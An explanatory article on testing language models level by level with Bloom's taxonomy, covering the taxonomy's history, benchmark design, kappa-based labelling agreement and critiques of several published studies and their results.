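# Testing Language Models Level by Level with Bloom's Taxonomy

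## Bloom's six levels and how language models are tested

Bloom's taxonomy is a classification of learning goals that a committee of American college examiners published in 1956. It runs from remembering facts, through understanding and using them, to judging work and creating something new. Since about 2023 researchers have also used it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tests of language models usually produce one overall score. Researchers who use the taxonomy assign each question to a level by the kind of thinking it requires and report a separate score for each level. A model that scores 80 per cent overall might score 95 per cent on questions of memory and 20 per cent on questions of judgement.

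An examiner can usually assume that a student who passes a hard examination knows the easier material. That assumption is less safe with a language model, which is why it helps to test each level separately. In *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave an example in which ChatGPT answered a demanding question correctly and got a simpler one wrong. They also objected that tests based on human exams reduced the results to a single score. If such cases are common, a user can learn little from the overall score about which tasks to trust a model with.

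### From the 1956 handbook to the 2001 revision

The taxonomy began as a way to save examiners work. Benjamin Bloom was associate director of the University of Chicago's Board of Examinations, which had to prepare comprehensive examinations every year. David Krathwohl, who worked on both the original taxonomy and its revision, recounts in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that Bloom hoped universities could share banks of test questions, with all the questions in a bank measuring the same learning goal. To do this, examiners needed a common vocabulary for what a question measured, which they lacked. Some teachers wanted their students to "really understand", others wanted them to "internalize knowledge", and nobody could tell whether they meant the same thing.

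An informal meeting at a psychologists' convention in Boston in 1948 led to a series of conferences, which more than thirty people attended between 1949 and 1953. The result was a handbook, *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), by Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues. It has six categories: Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation. The committee ordered them from simple to complex on the idea that complex behaviour contains simpler behaviour. If one category requires behaviour A, the next requires A and B together, and the one after that A, B and C. (Whether the levels really form a ladder of this kind is still in dispute.)

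Teachers and researchers later used the categories to check courses and tests, sorting the questions to see which kinds of thinking were missing. According to Krathwohl, these analyses almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall. The questions in a language model test can be sorted in the same way.

In 2001 a group under Lorin Anderson and Krathwohl published a revision that most work on language models follows. The group turned the category names from nouns into verbs, to match the way teachers state goals. Knowledge became Remember, Comprehension became Understand, and Synthesis became Create. Create also swapped places with Evaluate, so the revised order is Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate, Create. The group relaxed the strict hierarchy by allowing neighbouring levels to overlap. For example, explaining something (Understand) can be more complex than carrying out a familiar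 routine (Apply).

The largest change was a second dimension. A learning goal normally contains a verb and a noun: in "remember the law of supply and demand", the verb names what the student does and the noun names the material. The old Knowledge category had mixed the two. The revision separates them, and sorts the material into four knowledge types:

- Factual knowledge covers terms and details, such as the word "placebo".
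- Conceptual knowledge covers the relations between such elements, for example why random assignment makes two groups comparable.
- Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as calculating how well a vaccine works.
- Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about thinking, including one's own. A student who knows that she tends to misread percentages has some of it.

Four knowledge types and six levels make a grid of 24 cells, and a single goal can fall into more than one of them.

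### One vaccine trial at six levels

The revision defines each level through more specific cognitive processes, 19 in all. The table below lists them and illustrates the six levels with one subject. Suppose researchers give a new vaccine to 10,000 volunteers and an inactive injection to another 10,000. Over six months, 20 people in the vaccine group and 100 in the other group fall ill. The student has read a textbook chapter that defines the usual terms and gives the formula for a vaccine's efficacy, but does not discuss this trial.

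| Level | What it requires | Processes | Question about the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieving knowledge from long-term memory | recognising, recalling | What is the name for an inactive injection of this kind? |
| Understand | Working out what material means | interpreting, exemplifying, classifying, summarising, inferring, comparing, explaining | Explain why the trial needed a group that received no vaccine. |
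| Apply | Using a procedure in a given situation | executing, implementing | Calculate the vaccine's efficacy. |
| Analyze | Breaking material into parts and finding how they relate | differentiating, organising, attributing | Here are eight facts about the trial. Which of them bear on whether the vaccine caused the difference in illness? |
| Evaluate | Judging by criteria and standards | checking, critiquing | The manufacturer concludes that vaccinated people cannot infect others. Does this follow from the results? |
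| Create | Putting elements together into something new and coherent | generating, planning, producing | Design a study to find out whether vaccinated people infect their households less often. |

The groups in the Apply question are the same size, so the efficacy is 1 − 20/100, or 80 per cent. A student who has practised the formula is executing a familiar procedure. Choosing and adapting a method for an unfamiliar problem would be implementing, which, as Richard Mayer explains in *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), also draws on Understand. Apply includes both processes and sits between the lower levels, Remember and Understand, and the higher ones, Analyze, Evaluate and Create, so it is hard to place when researchers want only two groups. The raters in *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology* divided Apply questions between the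 two, counting a question as lower-order if it took one step of thinking, or if a memorised algorithm could replace the second step.

An Evaluate question can have a single right answer. Here, the manufacturer's conclusion does not follow, because the trial counted people who fell ill but did not measure whom they infected. Many designs would answer the Create question, some better than others, so whoever marks it needs explicit criteria, such as whether the design includes a comparison group and whether it tests household members without symptoms.

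Questions at the higher levels also draw on the lower ones. Designing the household study, for example, requires knowing what a comparison group is for. Bloom and colleagues therefore decided that a goal belongs in the most complex category that fits it.

The verb in a question does not settle its level, although teachers' guides often list verbs for each one. Take the question "Explain why the trial needed a group that received no vaccine." If the textbook chapter contains a paragraph explaining this, a student can memorize and repeat it, so the question tests Remember. If the chapter contains only definitions, the student has to work out that some people would have fallen ill anyway, and that without a second group there is no way to know how many. The verb lists also overlap. The verb "select" appears under at least four levels in a table from *Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy* (Stanny, 2016).

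The 1956 committee knew of this difficulty. In the handbook's example, two students solve the same algebra problem, one by remembering the solution from class and the other by reasoning from general principles. Bloom and colleagues concluded that an examiner can classify a test question only by knowing or assuming what the student learned beforehand. This is reasonable for a school class, but a language model has learned from an enormous body of text, and the person writing the test rarely knows what was in it. Explanations of why trials need a comparison group are easy to find in print, so a question meant to test Understand may well test Remember instead.

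### How a benchmark works

Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each consisting of a test question and its scoring rule. Every model receives the same items, and its score is usually the share it answers correctly.

Many items are multiple choice. *SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023), a science benchmark, includes the question "How many atoms are in 3.5 moles of arsenic atoms?" The prompt lists four numbers labelled A to D and instructs the model to reply with only a letter. The correct answer is D, 2.1 × 10²⁴. A computer can mark thousands of such replies in moments, and two laboratories that mark the same replies will get the same score.

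The multiple-choice format has drawbacks. Blind guessing earns about 25 per cent on items with four options. The position of the right answer can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 64 per cent of single-answer questions right in their original order, 73 per cent when the correct option always came first and 52 per cent when it always came last. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, a study of a medical school examination, cites earlier suggestions that evaluation and synthesis are harder to measure with multiple choice. The 1956 handbook nevertheless illustrates its categories largely with multiple-choice items, so the format can probably still test judgement of an argument to some extent. The limit is more serious for Create, because choosing among four finished designs does not show whether a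 model can produce one.

Alternatively, the model can answer in free text, but then the difficulty lies in scoring the answers. If there is a correct wording, a program can measure how closely the answer matches it. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for Chinese law, uses this method for a task in which the model has to recite a law article from its number. For another task, predicting a prison sentence from the facts of a case, it scores the distance between the predicted term and the real one. Neither method helps much with an open question that has many good answers.

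Researchers can pay people to mark such answers or have a second language model do it. The second model receives the answer, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, used Meta's Llama 3 to check other models' free-text replies against the correct answers. They checked a small subset of its verdicts by hand and found no errors, but did not guarantee that all the scores were accurate. Their items had known answers, which makes marking easier than it would be for the household study.

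Whatever the scoring method, the results are usually averaged over all items, which hides how well a model did on each kind of thinking. For example, a benchmark might have 80 Remember items and 20 Evaluate items. If one model gets 76 Remember items and 4 Evaluate items right, and another gets 64 and 16, both score 80 out of 100. Yet the first model recalls almost everything and fails four judgements in five, while the second is equally good at both. Anyone who wanted help checking arguments would be better off with the second model, but could not tell this from the overall score.

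Real benchmarks show gaps of a similar size. Huber and Niklaus ran a 2023 version of GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied and difficult tasks, and it averaged about 89 per cent accuracy. It scored only about 48 per cent on the task of classifying translation errors. Reporting each task separately would have exposed this weakness. But tasks do not always correspond to kinds of thinking. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has a separate score for college biology, but some of the biology questions require a simple fact and others require complex reasoning about a specific scenario, so someone has to look at the individual questions to separate them.

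### Sorting items and writing new ones

Researchers have used the taxonomy in two ways. They can sort existing test items into levels, which shows what a benchmark covers and allows them to recalculate old results for each level. They can also write new items for each level, which lets them fill gaps in coverage. Sorting takes less work, but it cannot add Create items to a benchmark that has none.

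Work from 2023 already shows both approaches, often combined. Zhang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 8,453 already labelled questions from *MoocRadar* (2023), which classifies exercises from online courses by level and knowledge type to model how students learn. They left out the Create level because the collection had too few exercises for it.

Sun and colleagues planned *SciEval* around the taxonomy, as Fei and colleagues did *LawBench*, and both teams then used mostly existing material. *SciEval* merges the six levels into four abilities: basic knowledge, knowledge application, scientific calculation and research ability. Most of its questions come from a public question-and-answer website and older datasets, but the team also wrote programs to generate new physics problems and added open-ended questions about twelve laboratory experiments. *LawBench* has 20 tasks and covers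 only the first three levels. It classes reciting an article of law as memorisation, finding the points in dispute between two parties as understanding, and predicting the charge as application. Fei and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks involve more than one level, and assigned each task to the level it mainly requires.

Later designers have moved further from Bloom's original scheme. LexEval, a second Chinese legal benchmark, also has six categories. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes them as beginning with Memorization and Understanding and ending with Generation and Ethics. Two benchmarks "based on Bloom's taxonomy" may therefore share only their lowest levels, so readers need to check what each level contains before comparing their scores.

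## Sorting existing benchmark questions into levels

To sort a benchmark into Bloom's levels, researchers decide what will carry a label, write down what each level means, have people or models assign the labels, measure how well the labellers agree, and settle the cases where they do not. These decisions affect the outcome more than one might expect. Huber and Niklaus sorted a set of popular benchmarks and placed most of the tasks at Apply and Analyze. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, sorted a partly overlapping set and concluded that most benchmarks concentrate on Remember and Understand. (This is not the Zhang whose team tested ChatGPT in 2023.)

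### Labelling whole tasks or single questions

A label can apply to a whole benchmark, to one of its subtasks, or to a single item. Labelling subtasks takes little effort and works well when all the items in a subtask have the same form. For example, every item in one BIG-Bench Hard subtask is a list of words to put in alphabetical order, so the same level fits them all.

Assigning a single level to a whole task works badly for MMLU, whose subtasks, such as college biology, mix recall with reasoning about a scenario. Huber and Niklaus had models label the level of 20 sample items from each task. For almost every task, the models gave nearly all the samples the same level, but the labels for MMLU varied.

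Suppose such a subtask has 60 recall questions and 40 scenario questions, and a model answers 95 per cent of the recall questions and 50 per cent of the scenario questions correctly. Its overall score is 77 per cent. Anyone who had labelled the whole subtask Remember would wrongly conclude that the model recalls facts unreliably, or, if they had labelled it Analyze, that it reasons fairly well. MMLU is not among the tasks to which Huber and Niklaus assigned levels, although all six of the technical reports they chose their benchmarks from used it.

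Labelling every item avoids the problem. *LLMMaps* (2023), an early proposal for showing test results in more detail, classifies each question in a dataset by level and draws the accuracy at each level as a layer of a pyramid. It also shows the number of questions at each level, since an accuracy based on only a handful of questions is unreliable. Labelling every question takes a lot of work, however. MMLU alone has more than 14,000 questions, and at that scale researchers usually have a model do the labelling.

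### Telling the labellers what the levels mean

Huber and Niklaus gave their models one short line for each level, with a list of typical verbs. Their lists put "select" under more than one level, as teachers' verb lists do. Zhang and colleagues used fuller definitions, close to those of the 2001 revision, and one worked example, which classified asking for the capital of France as Remember with factual knowledge. They told the model to explain its choice before giving the label, and not to solve the question.

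Even with good definitions, a labeller can confuse the thinking a question describes with the thinking it requires. One example from Zhang and colleagues is a question about a teacher who develops a new class curriculum on getting along with others. It asks what role this demonstrates, and the options include researcher, developer of the curriculum and facilitator of learning. They label the question Create because the teacher produces an original plan. But answering it only requires matching a description to a category, which the revised taxonomy calls classifying and places under Understand.

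Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed prompt makes the labels less subjective. It does make them more consistent, but it can also produce the same misreading thousands of times, so researchers still need to compare the labels with someone else's.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label, but it can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the others. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark about news articles that trigger cognitive biases, provides an example. Two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect in 50 articles and agreed on 45 of them, or 90 per cent. One found the effect in three articles and the other in four, so of those 45 agreements, only one was on an article where both found it, and 44 were on articles where neither did.

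Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the bandwagon effect, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.87, so kappa is only 0.23.

Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements alike. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a test of how well models understand public policy, annotators labelled 600 items independently and reached an unweighted kappa above 0.80 for the Bloom level. Huber and Niklaus preferred a measure that takes the order of the levels into account, because many tasks fall between two neighbouring levels. For example, evaluating an expression such as "true and not false" involves knowing how such expressions simplify, which they consider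 Understand, and carrying out the steps, which is Apply. Two annotators who split between these levels disagree less seriously than two who split between Remember and Create.

Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a penalty, wᵢⱼ, which is zero when the labels match and grows with the distance between them:

weighted κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first labeller put at level i and the second at level j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The fraction is therefore the average observed penalty divided by the average penalty expected by chance.

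Suppose two people label ten items, and each uses Understand three times, Apply four times and Analyze three times. They agree on eight items. On each of the other two, one person chose Understand and the other chose Apply. If the penalty is the distance in levels, the total penalty is 2, or 0.2 per item. Random labels at the same rates would be one level apart 48 per cent of the time and two levels apart 18 per cent of the time, for an average penalty of 0.84. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.84, or 0.76. If the two people had instead disagreed between Understand and Analyze on those two items, the average penalty would double and kappa would fall to 0.52.

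Many researchers square the distance, which makes distant disagreements count for more:

| Measure | Two disagreements between neighbouring levels | Two disagreements two levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identical labels | 80% | 80% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa, distance | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa, squared distance | 0.83 | 0.33 |

A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weights. With few items, weighting disagreements by squared distance can also let one disagreement dominate the result. In an illustration from *TripleGrader* (2026), a tool for grading extracted facts, three people grade four facts and the kappa is −0.32, although eleven of the twelve grades lie between 7 and 10. *TripleGrader* also points out that kappa measures consistency, so labellers can agree and still all be wrong.

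### The 43 tasks of Huber and Niklaus

Huber and Niklaus took their benchmarks from the technical reports for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Grok-2 and Claude 3, so their sample represents what AI companies were reporting in 2023 and 2024. They counted subtasks separately, which gave 43 tasks. Of these, 27 came from BIG-Bench Hard and nine from AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. The other seven were benchmarks without subtasks, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming exercises of HumanEval.

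Two annotators with expertise in computer science, but no training in pedagogy, labelled the tasks separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Most of the differences concerned reading tasks that also needed some reasoning. Huber and Niklaus report how well the final human labels agreed with those of four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku), but they do not give a kappa for the two annotators. For the levels, weighted kappa between the human and model labels ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 and averaged about 0.63. Huber and Niklaus took this as a sign that the labels were reliable.

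That seems a little generous. The published labels reproduce these kappas when disagreements are weighted by squared distance, which penalizes near misses only lightly. GPT-4 chose the same level as the people on 28 of the 43 tasks, and its unweighted kappa is 0.53 rather than 0.69. The four models matched the people on between 27 and 32 tasks, so each disagreed on at least a quarter. A few disagreements were large. For example, Claude 3 assigned Create to three tasks that involve tracking where objects end up after a series of swaps, while the people chose Apply.

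Agreement on knowledge types was much lower, at about 0.30. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the models were bad at this kind of labelling, and point out that GPT-4 sometimes chose metacognitive knowledge for tasks that require no reflection on one's own thinking. But the human labels may also explain some of the disagreement. The human labellers classed sorting words alphabetically and completing a sequence of brackets as factual knowledge. All four models classed both as procedural, which seems the better fit.

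Huber and Niklaus also trained a small language model to assign Bloom levels, using 21,380 learning objectives that were already labelled. On objectives it had not seen, it reached an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.) On the benchmark tasks, its agreement with the human labellers and the other models was close to zero, with a highest kappa of 0.04. For example, it assigned Create to answering questions about a table of penguins. Huber and Niklaus think it failed because a learning objective describes an ability in the abstract, with a verb that often indicates the level, while a benchmark task is a concrete problem. They abandoned the classifier and used the human labels.

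These labels placed one task at Remember, 11 at Understand, 15 at Apply and 16 at Analyze. No task reached Evaluate or Create, and none tested metacognitive knowledge. Fact-checking benchmarks, for example, could cover Evaluate, but Huber and Niklaus complained that companies did not routinely report such tests when they released a model.

They then averaged the task scores at each level. The models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. All three are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest only.

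| Level | Tasks | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Understand | 11 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Apply | 15 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Analyze | 16 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Evaluate | 0 | – | – | – |
| Create | 0 | – | – | – |

Huber and Niklaus concluded that models generally do better at the lower levels. The table only partly supports this, since all three models scored higher at Apply than at Understand, and Claude 3 scored lowest at Remember. Huber and Niklaus also tested seven smaller models, but only on BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval. Of the ten models, three had their lowest score at Analyze, four at Apply and three at Remember.

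The Remember scores are particularly hard to interpret because they come from one task, object counting. A typical item lists a head of broccoli, four garlics, a yam and several other things, and asks how many vegetables there are. The solver has to decide which objects are vegetables and add up the quantities. This takes very little recall, except perhaps of the fact that a yam is a vegetable, so a low score is not evidence of a poor memory. When Huber and Niklaus read the wrong answers, they found that models often misunderstood the question. Claude 3, for instance, counted fruits that were not in the list.

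A second reason for caution is that some of the task scores are far below what random guessing would produce, which suggests a fault in the prompts or the marking. Llama 3 scored 98 per cent on working out the order of three objects and 66 per cent with seven objects, but only 1 per cent with five. Claude 3 also scored 1 per cent on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, a yes-or-no task on which guessing would score about 50 per cent.

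Llama 3 scored below 25 per cent on four tasks with only two possible answers, three of them at Analyze and one at Understand. Excluding these four tasks raises its Analyze score from 0.59 to 0.71 and its Understand score from 0.68 to 0.72, which removes most of the gap between the two levels.

### The 23 benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues individually classified about 247,000 questions from 23 benchmarks, in five groups that cover mathematics, programming, professional exams, broad subject knowledge and common sense. They used CompassJudger, a language model built to judge other models' answers, to assign each question one level and one knowledge type.

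They concluded from the resulting charts that Remember and Understand questions dominate in mathematics, programming and common sense. Exam collections such as AGIEval and Humanity's Last Exam had more questions at the Apply, Analyze and Evaluate levels. Questions that tested Create or metacognitive knowledge were rare in all the benchmarks.

In a check on a sample of 800 questions, CompassJudger's labels agreed with those of two other models and three human experts between 90 and 97 per cent of the time in every group. But two labels counted as agreeing if they were no more than one level apart, as Understand and Apply are.

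Chance alone produces a lot of agreement under this rule. If two labellers pick at random from all six levels, there are 36 equally likely pairs of labels. Six are identical and ten are neighbours, so 16 of the 36, or 44 per cent, count as correct. In practice labels tend to bunch together. If both labellers pick at random from three neighbouring levels, such as Understand, Apply and Analyze, three of the nine pairs are identical and four are neighbours, so 78 per cent count as correct. A labeller who answered Apply every time would score 100 per cent against an expert who used only those three levels.

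If the labels did bunch this way, 90 per cent agreement would correspond to a kappa-like value of about 0.55, which is respectable but much less impressive. The published scores do not separate exact matches from near misses, so the true figure is unknown. The rule also counts as agreement the mistakes that matter most for the main conclusion. A model that labelled every Apply question as Understand would pass the check perfectly, and would make benchmarks look concentrated at the lower levels when they were not.

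Zhang and colleagues also used four indices to measure how evenly each benchmark spreads its questions across categories. Two are enough to show the pattern. The Shannon index is 0 when all questions fall into one category and 1 when every category has the same number. The Gini index is 0 when the spread is perfectly even and near 1 when a few categories hold almost all the questions.

The number of categories matters for reading these values. With n categories the Gini index cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, which for six levels is 0.833. The mathematics benchmarks have an average of 0.893, so the categories cannot be the six levels. They must be the 24 cells of the full grid of levels and knowledge types. The Shannon index can then be converted into something more intuitive, the number of equally full cells that would give the same value:

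| Benchmarks | Shannon index | Gini index | Equivalent number of equally full cells (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, including GSM8K | 0.355 | 0.893 | 3 |
| Programming | 0.447 | 0.851 | 4 |
| Group with CommonsenseQA | 0.492 | 0.833 | 5 |
| Group with MMLU | 0.575 | 0.799 | 6 |
| Professional exams | 0.615 | 0.773 | 7 |

(The table identifies two groups by a member because Zhang and colleagues exchange their names from one table to another.)

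A benchmark with all its questions at the Apply level, spread evenly over the four knowledge types, would have a Gini index of 0.833, exactly the value for the group with CommonsenseQA. A benchmark that covered all six levels equally but only one knowledge type would score 0.75, close to the professional exams. The indices measure variety, but they cannot identify a missing level. Low variety is also not always a fault. GSM8K is designed to test school arithmetic in word problems, so its questions would not be expected to fill the whole grid.

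### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. Of the 43 tasks in Huber and Niklaus, 27 come from BIG-Bench Hard, which consists largely of reasoning puzzles that earlier models found difficult. The 23 benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues exclude BIG-Bench Hard but include several large collections of subject questions, one with more than 54,000 items. These collections probably test a good deal of recall.

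The totals also depend on what counts as one task. Huber and Niklaus count a task once, however many questions it has, but count variants of a puzzle separately. Ordering three, five and seven objects therefore counts as three Analyze tasks, and tracking three, five and seven shuffled objects counts as three Apply tasks. Merging the variants would still leave Apply and Analyze ahead, with 13 and 14 tasks, so counting them separately explains only a little of the difference.

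The labels also seem to differ between the two studies, both of which cover GSM8K. In Huber and Niklaus's study, the people and all four models placed it at Apply, yet Zhang and colleagues describe their mathematics group as dominated by Remember and Understand. That description is hard to reconcile with their own worked example, in which calculating a patient's body mass index from a known formula is Apply, and with their overall map of the benchmarks, which puts mathematics towards the higher levels. They are also inconsistent about knowledge types, naming procedural and factual knowledge as the most common in the analysis, but naming factual and conceptual knowledge in the conclusion and describing procedural knowledge as neglected.

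Huber and Niklaus's count is more reliable because they published every label, but it covers a small set with an unusual number of puzzles. The claim that most benchmarks test mainly Remember and Understand is plausible for collections of subject questions, but the evidence for it is weak in mathematics and programming. The safest conclusion is that Create is rare or absent, as it is in both studies.

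Later papers have attributed the second finding to the first study. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) summarizes Huber and Niklaus as finding that existing tests mostly target Remember and Understand, but only 12 of the 43 tasks were at those levels. Zhang and colleagues credit Huber and Niklaus with finding a marked lack of analytical tasks, although Analyze was the largest group.

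Only one of the 43 tasks in Huber and Niklaus's study was programming, and there were no scores for Evaluate or Create. Yet *BloomEval* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as an annotation of programming tasks that exposed weak performance at the evaluative and creative levels. The scores also don't show a consistent decline from level to level, although the literature review in *DepthCharge* (2026) reports one, crediting what appears to be the same study to "Liu et al." *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) accurately summarizes the study in one line, saying that Huber and Niklaus mapped widely used benchmarks to the taxonomy and found an imbalance between levels.

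### Settling disagreements between labellers

When annotators disagree, someone has to choose a final label. In Huber and Niklaus, the two annotators talked until they agreed, which is feasible for 43 tasks. In *PolicyLLM*, disputed items went through two stages of review involving a senior expert.

Discarding disputed items is simpler than resolving them, but it can waste much of a collection. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025), three people labelled 898 reading items using a scheme other than Bloom's. At least two agreed on 86 per cent of the items, but all three agreed on only 53 per cent. Keeping only the unanimous labels would have discarded nearly half the items. The researchers instead reviewed the items with one dissenting vote by comparing each annotator's reasons with the text.

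Duan and colleagues needed a way to sort tens of thousands of mathematics problems. They first compared candidate models on 1,000 problems labelled by experts. Standard language models did almost as well as more expensive reasoning models on the easier labels, so they chose the three best standard ones: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The average kappa between these models and the experts was 0.81.

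The three models then labelled 74,602 problems from existing collections. What happened next depended on how far they agreed:

| Labels from the three models | How the final label came about | Share of labels that experts changed on review |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | Accepted directly | under 1.5% |
| Two the same | Majority label accepted | 7.2% |
| All different | A stronger reasoning model solved the problem and proposed a label, then human experts decided | 33.4% |

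Agreement between models is a fairly good guide to which labels need human attention, so experts can focus on the labels they are likely to change. The correction rates probably understate how often an expert working independently would have chosen a different label, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it.

Three models chose three different levels for a problem that asks for a proof that, for positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1, a/(b+c) + b/(c+a) + c/(a+b) is at least 3/2. One chose Apply, because the proof uses a known inequality. Another chose Analyze, because the solver first has to rearrange the expression into a suitable form, and the third chose Evaluate, because the solver has to check the bound. The expert settled on Analyze as the decisive operation. But the stronger model's solution also contained an Evaluate step, so the 1956 rule of using the most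 complex category that fits would have classified the problem as Evaluate.

### Whether other models recover the same labels

Duan and colleagues also tested whether 14 models, most of them newer than the three labellers, could name the level of a problem. They used 1,000 problems with equal numbers from each level, so random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The models' average accuracy ranged from 30 to 48 per cent when they saw only the problem, and from 42 to 58 per cent when they also saw the steps of a solution, without level labels. Grok-3 did best in both conditions.

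This looks inconsistent with the high agreement during labelling. The kappa of 0.81 on the expert-labelled set corresponds to roughly 84 per cent exact agreement, while the test results correspond to kappas of only about 0.16 to 0.50. Greater ability cannot explain why the labellers did better, since GPT-3.5-turbo was much older and weaker than Grok-3.

The most likely explanation is that the instructions differed. The labelling prompt had worked examples and cue words for the levels, and Duan and colleagues adjusted the wording and the order of the examples for each model. The models in the test had no labelled examples showing where Duan and colleagues draw the lines between levels. Another of their experiments suggests that such guidance can matter a lot. When Grok-3 labelled the steps of its own reasoning, removing the list of verbs for each level cut its agreement with the reference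 labels from 0.81 to 0.42.

Selection may also explain some of the gap. Duan and colleagues picked the three labellers that did best on the expert-labelled problems, so if the kappa of 0.81 was measured on those problems, it is probably somewhat too high.

Both results can therefore be true. A model can learn a particular team's conventions from a detailed prompt, but it cannot reliably guess them from the problem alone. The test measured how accurately models name a problem's level, which is different from solving the problem. Duan and colleagues, however, took the generally lower accuracy at higher levels as a sign that models are weaker at higher-order tasks. DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 38 per cent of the Create problems as Create, but this does not show how many of them it could have solved.

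Giving the 14 models the full labelling prompt would directly test this explanation by showing whether their accuracy rises to match that of the original three. If it did, anyone using the same instructions could reproduce the labels, but they still would not be comparable with labels from a team that defined the levels differently.

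## Writing new questions for each level

Sorting a benchmark's questions by level shows which levels it covers poorly, but someone still has to write the missing questions. Writing new questions lets an author choose the material, what the model has to produce and the scoring rule in advance. But the tasks at two levels may then differ in subject, format and scoring as well as in the kind of thinking they require. If they do, nobody can tell which difference caused a gap in the scores.

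The gaps between levels can be very large. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, tested six models on workplace tasks from the software company Atlassian. No model scored above 0.20 on the Remember tasks, but all six scored at least 0.84 on the Create tasks. These scores don't show that models create better than they remember, because the Remember tasks required facts and acronyms from inside the company, which the models had probably never seen, and the Create score measured only whether a text was coherent.

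### Which levels to keep

*TaxPraBen*, a benchmark for Chinese tax practice (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), kept only three of Bloom's levels "to simplify the evaluation": memorization, understanding and application. Fei and colleagues used the same three for *LawBench*.

The application level contains ten of the 14 datasets and about 4,100 of the 7,300 items. Its tasks range from calculating the tax due to drawing up a tax-saving plan for a company, although the revised taxonomy places planning under Create. Hu and colleagues found that application was the hardest of the three levels for the 19 models they tested, but a low average over such different tasks could come from poor arithmetic or from poor planning, so the scores for the separate datasets are more informative than the level score.

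*EduEval* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the levels more thoroughly. This benchmark for Chinese schools has 11,150 items in six categories: Memory, Understanding, Application, Reasoning, Creativity and Ethics. It has no separate categories for Analyze and Evaluate, so it cannot give a separate score for judgement. One task, marking pupils' essays against a rubric, clearly involves judging by criteria, but *EduEval* puts it under Application.

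They also drew on Webb's Depth of Knowledge, a four-level scale that teachers use to describe how demanding a task is. They argued that Bloom's taxonomy describes the type of mental operation, while Webb's scale describes its depth. The distinction is sensible, since comparing two sentences and comparing two novels are both analysis, but the novels take much more thought. However, they matched the two scales to each other: Memory and Understanding correspond to Webb's levels 1 and 2, Application and Reasoning to level 3, and Creativity to level 4. An item's category therefore almost determines its depth, so the second scale adds little information, and labeling each item independently on both scales would have added more.

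Ethics is a useful addition to a school benchmark because neither older scheme covers fairness, privacy or academic honesty. But ethics is a subject rather than a kind of thinking, so its questions can belong to different levels. Recalling a school's rule on plagiarism belongs to Remember, and judging whether a teacher treated two pupils fairly belongs to Evaluate. An ethics score is easier to interpret when reported separately from the levels, like a score for chemistry, than as a sixth level above Creativity.

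### A different task for each level

Wang and colleagues kept all six levels and assigned 14 common workplace tasks to them. The table gives one task from each level. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and three Llama models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Level | Task | Measure | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Explaining the company's acronyms | Correctness, from 0 to 1 | 0.10–0.20 |
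| Understand | Classifying customer feedback as positive, negative or neutral | Accuracy | 71–97% |
| Apply | Translating a request into the query language of Jira, an Atlassian product | Accuracy | 9–54% |
| Analyze | Detecting hallucinations (invented claims) | Share of answers with hallucinations; lower is better | 76–91% |
| Evaluate | Rating search queries from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation with human ratings, from −1 to 1 | 0.08–0.47 |
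| Create | Writing workplace texts | Coherence, from 0 to 1 | 0.84–0.97 |

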